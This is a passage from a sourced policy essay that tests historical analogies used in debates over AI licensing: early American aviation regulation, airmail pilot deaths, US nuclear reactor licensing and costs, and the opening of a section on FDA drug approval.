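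In 1925 a board appointed by President Coolidge found that Europe, which regulated aviation, had more air passenger and cargo traffic than the United States. This counts against the view that flying needed a period without rules, but it is poor evidence that the rules helped. The board blamed the American lag on a lack of airports and airways, and Johnson notes that nearly every European government nationalised its airlines, so public money may explain Europe's lead better than licensing does.

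The federal government was also involved in American aviation in these years. The Post Office began flying the mail in 1918. Otto Praeger, the official in charge, recalled that some well-known aircraft manufacturers came to Washington to urge him not to try it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Delivering the Mail Was Once One of the Riskiest Jobs in America*. Congress opened the routes to private carriers in 1925, and airlines depended on mail contracts until the mid-1930s because they could not cover their costs from passengers alone.

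The mid-1920s are a poor choice of date for LeCun's comparison, because Congress passed its first aviation law then. He is right that nobody in 1926 could have written sensible rules for jets, but the law didn't need them, because it let officials examine the design of each new aircraft, whatever its engine, and change their rules as aircraft changed. The Locomotive Acts, by contrast, fixed speeds and crew sizes in the statute itself.

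### Who asked for the Air Commerce Act

Herbert Hoover became Commerce Secretary in March 1921, and within months more than fifty aviation executives had petitioned the president for federal leadership. That December Hoover wrote to a congressman that aviation was "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the federal government". Johnson takes the quotation from Komons's history, *Bonfires to Beacons*.

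The executives had practical reasons. Manufacturers hoped that certificates of airworthiness would weed out bad designs and reassure buyers. Airlines feared that each state would write its own rules, making it hard to fly between states. Both wanted the government to provide lit airways and navigation aids. According to the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Transportation Safety Regulations* (2024), a briefing for Congress, transport companies often drop their opposition to regulation when one federal regulator would replace up to 51 sets of rules.

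Charles Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, calls Hoover's remark "not quite" accurate. Downs, an archivist at the National Archives, describes a divided lobby whose manufacturers distrusted one another. Several bills failed, and Hoover mishandled the drafting of one and annoyed the congressmen he needed. (Downs makes a slip of his own by having Wilbur Wright, who died in 1912, testify in 1925.)

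Two events in 1925 changed the situation. A new law opened the mail routes to private carriers, so firms that no federal official had inspected would soon be flying the mail. Then General Billy Mitchell, a war hero, accused the administration of criminal neglect after a navy airship crashed. His allies in Congress wanted a single department for all military and civil aviation. Coolidge disliked the cost and asked a banker friend, Dwight Morrow, to lead an inquiry. Morrow's board heard 99 witnesses, half of them fliers, and recommended a small bureau in Hoover's department. Komons thought the Act passed "due in large measure to the political skills of Calvin Coolidge".

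The aviation industry did ask for rules, and it had been asking for five years before it got them. It is less clear that its requests were decisive, since Congress acted once it had airmail to protect and Coolidge wanted to stop a rival plan.

The industry also helped draft the legislation. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and a founder of the National Aeronautic Association, wrote much of the House bill and lobbied for a strong version. Coolidge's administration then put him in charge of enforcing it, and the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* honours him in that role. Today's critics would call this regulatory capture. But few people in 1926 understood both law and aircraft, so the government may not have had many other candidates.

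### What the Act did, and how lightly

The stated purpose of the *Air Commerce Act of 1926* was "to encourage and regulate the use of aircraft in commerce". It first required the Commerce Secretary to foster flying by encouraging airports, mapping airways and supporting research. Then, to regulate aviation, it required him to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots and other crew, and write traffic rules. He also had to investigate accidents and publish their causes.

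This was full licensing for commercial flying between states, since nobody could operate without a certificate. Congress later applied the same principle to drugs and nuclear reactors. But anyone who was denied a certificate or lost one could ask for a public hearing under the Act. The Secretary had 20 days to hold it and ten more to decide.

The system had large gaps. MacCracken had wanted federal licences for all flying, but defenders of states' rights won an exemption for flights within a single state. An unlicensed pilot in an uninspected plane could therefore legally use the same federal airways as an airliner, as long as he obeyed the traffic rules. Downs says the states never used the powers Congress left to them. The final bill also dropped criminal penalties, though it strengthened the civil ones.

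The government did little of the inspecting itself. The Secretary could accept reports from qualified people who worked for the manufacturer or the owner. To save money, the work went to existing bureaus of the Commerce Department, with MacCracken's branch coordinating them. The department also ran the airways, so when it investigated a crash it might be investigating its own mistakes. Downs attributes the later creation of an independent investigator to this conflict.

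Johnson argues that such rules helped win the public's trust, and that officials stressed safety for that reason. But *The Nation* published an article called "Is It Safe to Fly?" in October 1930, and *Reader's Digest* published "Flying is Still Dangerous" in July 1934. Charles Lindbergh's solo flight from New York to Paris in May 1927, a year after the Act became law, also made the country enthusiastic about aircraft. Crediting the rules with the boom that followed would require separating their effect from his, and nobody has found a way to do that.

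The American system took its present shape over half a century.

| Year | Law | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | State law in Connecticut | Licences for pilots in one state |
| 1926 | Air Commerce Act | Federal registration, licences, airworthiness ratings, traffic rules and accident investigation |
| 1938 | Civil Aeronautics Act | An independent agency, with control of airline fares and routes as well as safety |
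| 1958 | Federal Aviation Act | The Federal Aviation Agency, now the FAA, with one system for civil and military airspace |
| 1978 | Airline Deregulation Act | An end to control of fares and routes; safety certification stayed |

The FAA, the agency that Amodei wants to copy, dates only from 1958. Two airliners had collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard, and Congress responded by putting civil and military traffic under a single authority. The American Historical Association says people have long regarded the FAA and its predecessors as "tombstone" agencies, which act only after somebody dies. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for a regulator that learns from accidents than for what Amodei proposes, a regulator with the power to stop a disaster that has not yet happened.

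### How many airmail pilots died

Writers often cite the deaths of airmail pilots to show how dangerous early flying was. In the essay *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (27 November 2026), Wittasek says that 32 of the roughly 230 pilots in the first airmail service were killed. Johnson repeats a far more alarming claim from David Courtwright's *Sky as Frontier*, that only eight of the first 40 pilots the Post Office hired were alive eight years later.

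The Postal Service's own record is the best check. USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department* (2023) gives pilots' names and dates of service, and marks those who died on duty. USPS's illustrated history of airmail gives a total of 34 deaths among about 200 pilots between August 1918 and September 1927.

| Claim | Who it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 34 of about 200 | Post Office pilots killed in crashes, 1918–1927 | USPS |
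| 32 of about 230 | Men who flew mail for the Post Office, 1918–1927 | Smithsonian magazine, Wittasek |
| 43 | Pilots and mechanics, 1918–1927 | Los Angeles Times (1993) |
| 32 of the first 40 | Early pilots dead within eight years, from any cause | Johnson |

Wittasek's figure is roughly right. About one pilot in six or seven died, depending on which total is correct. The figure of 43 is higher because it includes mechanics.

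The list of pilots does not support the claim about the first 40. At least 14 of the men marked as killed joined in 1920 or later, when the Post Office had already hired more than 40 pilots. That leaves at most 20 deaths on duty among the first 40, so the claim could be true only if a dozen others had left the service and died elsewhere. The Smithsonian's version also gives 32 deaths, but for the whole service, so a simpler explanation may be that somebody applied that total to the first 40 pilots.

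The Smithsonian article also wrongly says that six pilots died in the first week of operation. The list shows only a handful of pilots at work when the Post Office took over the flying in August 1918.

Even an accurate share of pilots killed is a poor measure of danger, because some men flew for eight years, others for a few weeks, and one only on 13 August 1920. Deaths per mile are a better measure, and they can be calculated from Post Office figures. A newspaper report in the archive Utah Digital Newspapers gives totals of 1,313,379 miles and 19 deaths for the third year of service, which ended in the spring of 1921. That is one death for every 69,000 miles, or about 25 crossings of the continent. Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail* gives one pilot death for roughly every 115,000 miles in 1919. The two rates may not be exactly comparable, since the 19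 deaths may include people who were not pilots. The Post Office attributed part of the rise to the new transcontinental route, which crossed the Rockies.

### What made flying safer

The airmail then became safer, years before the Air Commerce Act. Atlas Obscura counts 35 deaths between 1918 and 1926, 15 of them in 1920. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* says that Post Office pilots had no fatal accidents in 1922. That can't be true of the calendar year, because USPS records that Walter Smith died after crashing at the Indiana State Fair that September. The magazine may mean the government's 1922 fiscal year, which ran from July 1921 to June 1922.

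The government brought about this improvement as the operator of the service, not as a regulator. It fitted instruments to its planes and set up beacons and lighted emergency fields along the route. The lights mostly came in 1923 and 1924, so they cannot explain a safe year before that. Pilots had also pressed for safety. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they went on strike until the Post Office agreed not to send them into severe weather unless their own field managers had test-flown the route. The strike was in 1919 and deaths peaked the following year, so the agreement cannot have done much good at first.

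A fair test of the 1926 Act would compare deaths per mile for the same kind of flying before and after it. The airmail record doesn't allow this comparison, because the Post Office stopped flying in 1927 and private carriers took over with other aircraft. Before the Act, no federal agency was responsible for recording civil accidents nationwide. Anyone who claims that the Act cut the death rate by a given amount should specify whose flights they are counting.

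Several other changes at the same time could each have reduced deaths, even without inspections. Lighter and more powerful air-cooled engines came on the market in the mid-1920s, and new designs replaced worn-out army surplus planes. Metal monoplanes replaced wood and fabric biplanes. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body founded in 1915, developed engine cowlings and ways to keep ice off wings. In the 1930s public works agencies built almost 500 airports and improved about as many others.

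Airlines were also becoming larger and better organised. From 1929 the Postmaster General, Walter Brown, used mail contracts to favour carriers he thought strong enough to build up passenger service. Senate investigators charged that he had done this illegally, and in 1934 President Roosevelt cancelled the contracts and gave the mail to the army, whose pilots had many accidents before the private carriers returned. The army pilots used the same airways as the airlines, so their accidents suggest that safety depended heavily on crews and equipment suited to the job. Licensing may still have helped, because the airline pilots they replaced had licences and the airlines' aircraft had certificates.

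It is also hard to separate the effect of regulation from other causes of safer flying, because the Act that set up inspections also authorised the government to build beacons, run airways and collect weather reports for pilots. Some of the safety gains from better navigation are therefore due to the Act, though not to its licensing clauses. People who want to copy the FAA for AI are usually thinking of the inspections, and seldom of the public spending that came with them.

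The case for a public authority is strongest in traffic control. A careful airline can choose good planes and train its pilots, but it can't keep other planes out of its path. In 1935 the Commerce Department encouraged a group of airlines to set up the first three control centres, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission records that the government took them over the following year. The Grand Canyon collision later exposed gaps in the system's coverage.

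Regulators probably deserve real credit for the safety of flying, but nobody has shown how much, and in the United States the improvement started without them. LeCun's account of iterative refinement fairly describes the engineering, but he leaves out that the refinement also included a public authority's duty, from 1926, to find out what had gone wrong in each accident and publish it.

### Safety rules and the control of fares

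All three tales usually leave out the economic half of American aviation regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave the government power over what airlines charged, where they flew and who could start one. In testimony to a Senate committee, Sitaraman (2025) explained that Congress, coming out of the Depression, wanted to stabilise the industry, guarantee service to smaller places and prevent "destructive competition". It treated airlines much as it treated railways and utilities.

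Economists came to dislike the system, and Congress abolished it in 1978. The federal government gave up almost all control of fares but kept certifying aircraft and airlines, a change the American Historical Association sums up as a choice between "fear" and "fare". Flying became safer after 1978, although some people had predicted that competition would make airlines cut corners.

This matters to both sides of the argument about AI. Someone who says that aviation regulation was expensive and protected incumbents may be describing the control of fares and routes, which Amodei does not propose. Someone who says that regulation made flying safe should not assume the 1938 controls were needed, since safety kept improving without them. The later record shows that a mature industry could do without the protection, but not whether protected profits helped young airlines pay for safer planes in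 the 1940s. According to the same briefing, though, as accidents became rarer, both parties in Congress gave the FAA less money for regulators, and more of its oversight passed to private companies.

The boundary between the two kinds of rule is not always clear. Congress seems to have seen the danger of favoring particular companies in 1926, because that year's Act barred the Secretary from granting anyone an exclusive right to an airway or airport. In 1938, however, Congress let officials decide who could enter the airline business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Amodei's proposal does not limit the number of AI companies or their prices, and it applies only to models above a threshold of computing power. But a test that costs every developer the same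 amount is hardest on the smallest developer it covers. Chisholm makes a similar complaint about the waivers that drone operators need. To judge whether an AI bill is more like the 1926 law or the 1938 law, a reader would need to know what the tests cost, who may carry them out, and how quickly a company can appeal.

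## Nuclear licensing and the halt in American reactor orders

Aviation grew for decades under federal licensing. Nuclear power also grew under federal licensing until American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s. Opponents of AI licensing often blame that halt on the agency that licensed the reactors.

The tale that licensing halted American reactor orders is persuasive in its strong form. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 with the power to refuse any commercial reactor. Utilities had ordered 42 reactors in 1973. They ordered four in 1975 and none after 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Coal stations supplied much of the electricity instead, and their smoke has killed far more people than American reactors have.

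The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) uses this history to warn against a single agency for all AI. According to the article, many energy analysts blame the slowdown on the concentration of authority in the NRC and its predecessor, and the Trump administration accuses the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks".

### Nixon's thousand reactors

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), told a version of this story in a podcast interview, transcribed as Huberman Lab's *Marc Andreessen*. He said that Richard Nixon launched Project Independence in 1971 to build 1,000 reactors by 1980 and free the country from oil. He said that Nixon also created the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and that the NRC "did not authorize a new nuclear plant in the U.S. for 40 years".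 Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle, the idea that inventors must prove a technology harmless before they release it, and said that people in Washington now wanted to apply it to AI.

The details change between tellings. In Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto, as quoted in Nucleation Capital's *Marc Andreessen’s Pronuclear Techno-Optimism* (2023), Nixon calls for a thousand plants in 1973, with a deadline of 2000. a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024) again gives the year as 1971. A blog post, *Terrifying an entire generation with the illusion of scarcity* (2026), quotes Andreessen as saying that the NRC approved no new plant *design* for 40 years, and that the number built out of the thousand "rounds to zero".

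Nixon announced Project Independence on 7 November 1973, weeks after Arab oil producers had cut off shipments to the United States. He wanted the country to be able to meet its energy needs from its own resources by 1980. His speech, *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, mentions coal, natural gas, oil shale and the Alaska pipeline as well as nuclear power, but sets no target of 1,000 reactors or any other number. His first emergency measure was to stop power stations from switching from coal to oil. He also asked for faster licensing, saying that it took ten years to bring a reactor into service and that he wanted it to take six. He made this request more than a year before the NRC opened.

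The number may come from forecasts. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both ran and regulated the nuclear programme, expected the country to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt. The final Project Independence report was less ambitious, calling for nuclear power to make up 30 to 40 per cent of generating capability within ten or fifteen years, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), a history by Department of Energy staff.

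Andreessen is half right about who created the NRC. Nixon proposed it in 1973, but Gerald Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, two months after Nixon resigned. Congress split up the AEC because critics said an agency could not both promote reactors and judge their safety. The NRC took over the AEC's licensing of private reactors, which had been required since 1954.

The claim about 40 years without a new plant is wrong as it stands. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, the NRC issued 48 construction permits between 1975 and 1979. It also issued 68 full-power operating licences between 1975 and 1996, compared with 64 issued in all the years before the NRC opened. The country had 42 working reactors at the end of 1973 and 112 at the end of 1990, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from 4.5 to 19 per cent.

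The claim has some basis, though. Nobody received permission to start building a reactor between 1979 and 2012, and "rounds to zero" is correct if Andreessen counts only reactors that utilities ordered after Nixon's speech. The version about designs is false, because the NRC certified two new reactor designs in 1997, one in 1999 and one in 2006.

Andreessen is also wrong about Japan. The 2026 post quotes him as saying that France and Japan both ran almost entirely on nuclear power for a long time. France has drawn roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its electricity from reactors, but Japan was getting only about 30 per cent before the Fukushima accident of 2011. ProPublica names Andreessen and Peter Thiel, another investor, among the most powerful critics of the NRC and notes that both have investments in nuclear energy.

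### How a utility got permission

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, though owners would need a licence. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history, the country had no immediate need for the electricity, but officials feared falling behind other nations.

Licensing had two steps, as Lochbaum (2014) describes in *Nuclear Licensing*. A utility first applied for a construction permit, which let it build the plant but not run it, and then applied for an operating licence near the end of construction. According to Smith, in an article for *Ecology Law Quarterly*, officials in the first review considered the design and its effects on the environment at that site, and issued the permit if they had reasonable assurance that the utility could build and operate the plant safely. In the second review they considered the finished, or nearly finished, plant.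 Opponents could demand a hearing at either step, before judges who worked for the NRC but were independent of its staff, and could then appeal to the commissioners.

The test is still "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", as Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024), a group that supports new reactors, puts it. Andreessen told his interviewer that nuclear companies had to prove reactors would never melt down, which no engineer can do, but American law never required that. Officials could still interpret "reasonable" and "adequate" strictly, and critics of the NRC have a better argument on that point.

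Under two-step licensing, a utility had to spend almost all the money before it knew whether it could run the plant. Long Island's Shoreham plant is the extreme case. The NRC granted it a full-power licence in April 1989, but it shut two months later and never restarted. The county and the state had delayed the licence for years by refusing to take part in planning an evacuation, and the state then arranged for the plant to close.

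Officials could also change the requirements after construction had started. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 led to new rules on fire protection, and the accident at Three Mile Island led to many more. Utilities often began work with the design only partly finished, so a new rule could require them to tear out newly installed pipes and cables.

In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created an alternative process that combined the construction permit and operating licence in one decision, but by then orders for new reactors had stopped. The NRC counts about 100 plants that began the licensing process over the decades and did not complete it "for various reasons".

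### Orders and cancellations in the 1970s

The reasons are easier to sort out with the dates side by side. The figures are from the Energy Information Administration.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power licences | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Calvert Cliffs ruling, July |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 6 | |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 | Oil embargo, October |
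| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 | Electricity demand stalls; banks' prime rate reaches 12% |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 | NRC opens, January |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 | |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 | |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | Three Mile Island accident, March |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 | NRC resumes licensing, February |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 | |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 | |

The sharpest change in regulation came in 1971. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland argued that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to consider all of a reactor's effects on the environment, such as the warm water it discharged, and not just radiation. A federal appeals court agreed. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8*, a history on the website of the American Nuclear Society, the nuclear profession's main society, quotes the judges as saying that the AEC had "made a mockery"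 of environmental law. The AEC chose not to appeal and rewrote its procedures, while applications piled up. Hearings on emergency cooling systems lasted a year and a half and added to public worry about safety.

Utilities nonetheless ordered 80 reactors in the next two years, more than in any other two-year period. By 1974 the AEC had cleared the backlog. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* records 13 operating licences issued in ten months of that year. Meanwhile, utilities were facing tougher terms from lenders and doubting that demand for electricity would keep growing.

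American electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year for decades, doubling every ten years, and utilities had ordered plants on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil shock, use barely changed in 1974 and then grew at less than half the old rate. Inflation pushed up both construction costs and interest rates. In April 1974 Consolidated Edison, New York City's electricity company, skipped its dividend for the first time in almost ninety years, which frightened investors in other utilities. Nine reactor orders were cancelled that year, before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission existed.

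The Three Mile Island accident happened too late to explain the halt in reactor orders. On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operator mistakes at the Pennsylvania plant led to the melting of part of a reactor's core. But Holl and colleagues write that there was already a "de facto national moratorium" on buying reactors when Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, and utilities had cancelled 53 orders by the end of 1978. The accident must have had more to do with the 71 cancellations that followed. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980, and utilities with half-built plants faced new requirements just as interest rates climbed towards a peak of more than 20 per cent.

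Ballot measures did not stop the orders either. In June 1976 Californians rejected a measure to halt nuclear construction by two to one, and voters in several other states rejected similar measures that autumn. But California's legislature had just barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way of disposing of their waste. The federal government still has not approved one, so state law, rather than the NRC, blocked new reactors in the largest state.

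The slump in demand cannot be the whole explanation, because utilities also postponed coal stations but kept building them through the 1980s, while they gave up on reactors altogether. An opponent of regulation can argue that reactors looked like the worse choice because of the rules of the early 1970s, whose cost became clear only after a few years of building. If so, the tale has the wrong agency and date but is right that regulation was responsible. Whether that argument holds depends on why reactors became so expensive.

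### What made reactors expensive

Some of the later increase in reactor prices was a correction, because the early prices were too low. In the 1960s manufacturers sold several plants at fixed prices to start a market, and lost heavily on them. Utilities then rushed to buy reactors without such guarantees, ordering 75 within four years of the first commercial sale. By 1967, according to Holl and colleagues, utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when the largest in operation produced 255, and nobody knew what plants of that size would cost.

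Bernard Cohen, a physicist who campaigned for nuclear power, made the classic case against the regulators in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He wrote that between the early and late 1970s, new requirements raised the amount of steel in a plant of given output by 41 per cent, concrete by 27 per cent, piping by 50 per cent and electrical cable by 36 per cent. Changes during construction added to the cost, he argued, because crews stood idle while engineers redrew the plans. Cohen concluded that this "regulatory ratcheting" had quadrupled the cost of a plant after inflation.

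His figures for materials are hard to dismiss, but they do not explain a quadrupling of cost. Most of the increase must have come from delay and disorder, and utilities differed greatly in how they coped with the same rules. Florida Power & Light started its second St Lucie reactor in 1977 and finished it in about six years, through the aftermath of Three Mile Island, while other companies took twice as long. If the rules alone had determined the cost, plants that opened in the same years should have cost roughly the same, but some cost several times as much as others.

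Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, tried to divide the rise in construction costs by cause. They used five decades of American data, including a federal series of cost estimates for a standard plant. "Soft" costs, such as engineering and the supervision of workers, accounted for over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Safety requirements caused about half of the rise in the remaining, direct costs. Together, these figures imply that safety rules directly caused less than a quarter of the total rise. The team also found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, although builders normally expect costs to fall with practice, and that workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had assumed.

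However, less than a quarter is only the minimum share attributable to regulation. A utility needs more engineers and supervisors partly because inspectors want every weld documented, and no accounting category separates that work from the supervision a badly run site needs anyway. Cohen would attribute most of the soft costs to regulation, while someone who blames management would attribute very little. The true share is somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the cost data.

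Interest makes the division even harder. If a utility borrows a total of $1 billion in equal instalments at the end of each year of construction, then after n years at an interest rate of r, it owes ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)/(rn) billion dollars.

| | Six years to build | Twelve years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 6% interest | $1.16 billion | $1.41 billion |
| 12% interest | $1.35 billion | $2.01 billion |

Doubling the construction time adds about $240 million of debt, doubling the interest rate adds about $190 million, and doing both adds almost $850 million. Nearly half of that last figure comes from the combination of delay and high rates, which occurred together around 1980. A critic of the NRC can attribute that portion to the delay, and a defender can attribute it to the Federal Reserve, without making an arithmetic mistake.

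Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built worldwide. Costs rose steeply in the United States, beginning with reactors started in the late 1960s, well before the NRC existed. They rose much more gently in several other countries and fell in South Korea. The study does not estimate how much of the increase was due to regulation. It concludes that nothing inherent in the technology forces costs up, so American rules and American management could both have contributed.

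In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) criticised the study for using data selectively, for including early demonstration reactors, which they said distort the trend, and for using "overnight" cost. Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night. It leaves out interest, which makes slow projects look cheaper than they were (see the table above). Critics have also questioned the South Korean figures because they came from the industry.

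France is the better-documented case. In 1974 its government responded to the oil shock with a plan to build reactors in bulk. One state-owned utility ordered them from one supplier in a few standard models, and local opponents had far fewer chances to go to court than Americans did. French costs still rose, which counts against the claim that American-style licensing was the main cause of rising costs. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler 2010) covers all 58 reactors and finds a substantial increase. *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque 2015) uses better figures from the French state auditor and finds a smaller one. Costs went up when the French moved to a larger, newer model and came down as they repeated a model. American utilities bought from four manufacturers, hired many different engineering firms and rarely built the same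 plant twice.

South Korea also repeated its designs, often several times at one site, with a state company in charge. Good management may not fully explain its low costs. In 2012 and 2013 it had to shut several reactors after investigators found parts with forged safety certificates.

Besides standard designs, both countries had state utilities with government backing, which could keep building through a slump. France ended up with so much nuclear capacity that it became a large exporter of electricity. A private American utility in 1975 had shareholders who wanted dividends and state regulators who might not let it charge customers for a plant they did not need. Even Andreessen's firm, a16z, puts more weight on these factors than he does. One of its articles argues that success in nuclear power is "much more about project management, financing, and policy" than about engineering or safety.

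The effect of the halt depends on what utilities would have built otherwise. If they had completed all 124 reactors they cancelled by 2003, and these had run as well as the 104 then operating, the extra reactors would have supplied nearly another quarter of the country's electricity that year, enough to replace almost half of its coal-fired power. But utilities cancelled many of them because nobody needed the power yet, and customers would have paid for idle plants in the 1980s. Without stricter rules, utilities would probably have built fewer than 124 extra reactors, and air pollution would have fallen by less than if they had completed them all.

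### What happened when the NRC said yes

The NRC approved two new reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia on 9 February 2012, using the combined licence. The utility had applied in March 2008 and expected the reactors to enter service in 2016 and 2017 at a total cost of about $14 billion. They entered service in July 2023 and April 2024 and cost more than $30 billion.

Regulation caused some of this. In 2009 the NRC required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, and Westinghouse, the designer, had to rework the building around the reactor. The NRC also had to approve many changes during construction. But the builders started with an incomplete design, and factories delivered prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. The NRC had also licensed two reactors of the same design in South Carolina in 2012. Their owners abandoned them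 four months after the bankruptcy, having spent about $9 billion.

Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but utilities finished only two. They never began serious construction on most of the others, because fracking had made gas cheap and demand for electricity had stopped growing. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether licensing halted reactor orders. It shows that refusal by the NRC was not what kept the number at two, but it doesn't rule out an effect of regulation, because the rules in force could make an approved reactor too expensive to build.

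ProPublica notes that only three reactors have opened in the United States in the past 25 years. One was a unit in Tennessee that the Tennessee Valley Authority began in the 1970s and finished in 2016.

### The 2025 orders

President Trump acted on the tale on 23 May 2025, signing four executive orders meant to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The New Republic reports that the orders offer subsidies for work ranging from uranium enrichment to waste disposal, and let companies build and start small reactors without going through NRC licensing. Valar Atomics, one of the start-ups that stood to gain, had raised its first $19 million only that February.

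One order gives the NRC no more than 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and requires it to rewrite its regulations. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that the White House budget office now oversees the agency's rule-making, and that the NRC must consult the Departments of Defense and Energy on radiation limits, although both have an interest in building reactors faster. Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, before his term ended.

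The order also asks the NRC to reconsider its long-standing assumption that the harm from radiation rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level, and its long-standing rule that plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Critics say that nobody can measure the harm from very small doses, so regulators can always demand another precaution. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) replies that nobody has a well-tested alternative. It also blames AI companies for putting new pressure on nuclear regulators by claiming to need electricity urgently. People who cite nuclear power's history to oppose AI regulation can therefore also use AI's demand for electricity to argue for loosening nuclear rules.

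The NRC had begun to move faster before Trump signed the orders. Congress had told it in 2024 to license reactors more efficiently, and on 29 May 2025, six days after the signing, the NRC approved a small reactor design from NuScale about two months ahead of schedule. Shorter reviews are worth having, but Vogtle suggests that their effect is limited. An 18-month limit on its review would have saved about two and a half of the fifteen years between the application and the first electricity.

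### The other nuclear tale

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Sam Altman's model for overseeing AI, had inspectors with narrow powers for most of its history. At first they could visit only the reactors and materials that governments had agreed to let them inspect. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and the IAEA did not inspect. The non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, obliged members without nuclear weapons to declare all their nuclear material, but it did not require the nuclear powers to accept inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Even in member countries, inspectors mainly checked that declared material was still there. Iraq was a member and ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors had been visiting, which they discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors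 could report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but they could not stop one. The historian Röhrlich explains in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay on the comparison with AI, that governments adopted the tools they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The agency also helped countries acquire civilian nuclear technology, and Vermeer accepts that the American initiative behind it probably sped up the spread of weapons, even as it produced much of the system that now restrains them. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol that gave inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, but only in countries that choose to sign it.

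## Thalidomide, drug approval and the drug lag

Some people who want governments to license AI take their model from medicine instead of nuclear power. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States, and the AI Now Institute traces proposals for an "FDA for AI" to 2017. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested the idea at a congressional hearing in 2023.

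In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's top economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release AI models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The technology industry and other White House officials objected, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts. When Trump signed an order on 2 June, his adviser David Sacks said it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)). In September Sacks told a G20 meeting that an FDA for AI would be a "disaster", because drugs can take years to approve and AI companies release new models every two months, according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026).

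A month later Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called for the FDA-style approval system that Sacks had rejected (Shibu 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). He argued that a drug company has to convince the FDA before selling a drug, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least as much (IT之家 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*).

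The FDA owes much of its prestige to the story of Frances Kelsey and thalidomide. Opponents of an FDA for AI prefer the story of the drug lag, a delay in the arrival of good drugs that they blame on the 1962 law. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay replying to Hassett, calls the people who died waiting an "invisible graveyard". Ross Marchand, who heads a taxpayers' group, makes a similar argument in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026).

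### What Kelsey asked for

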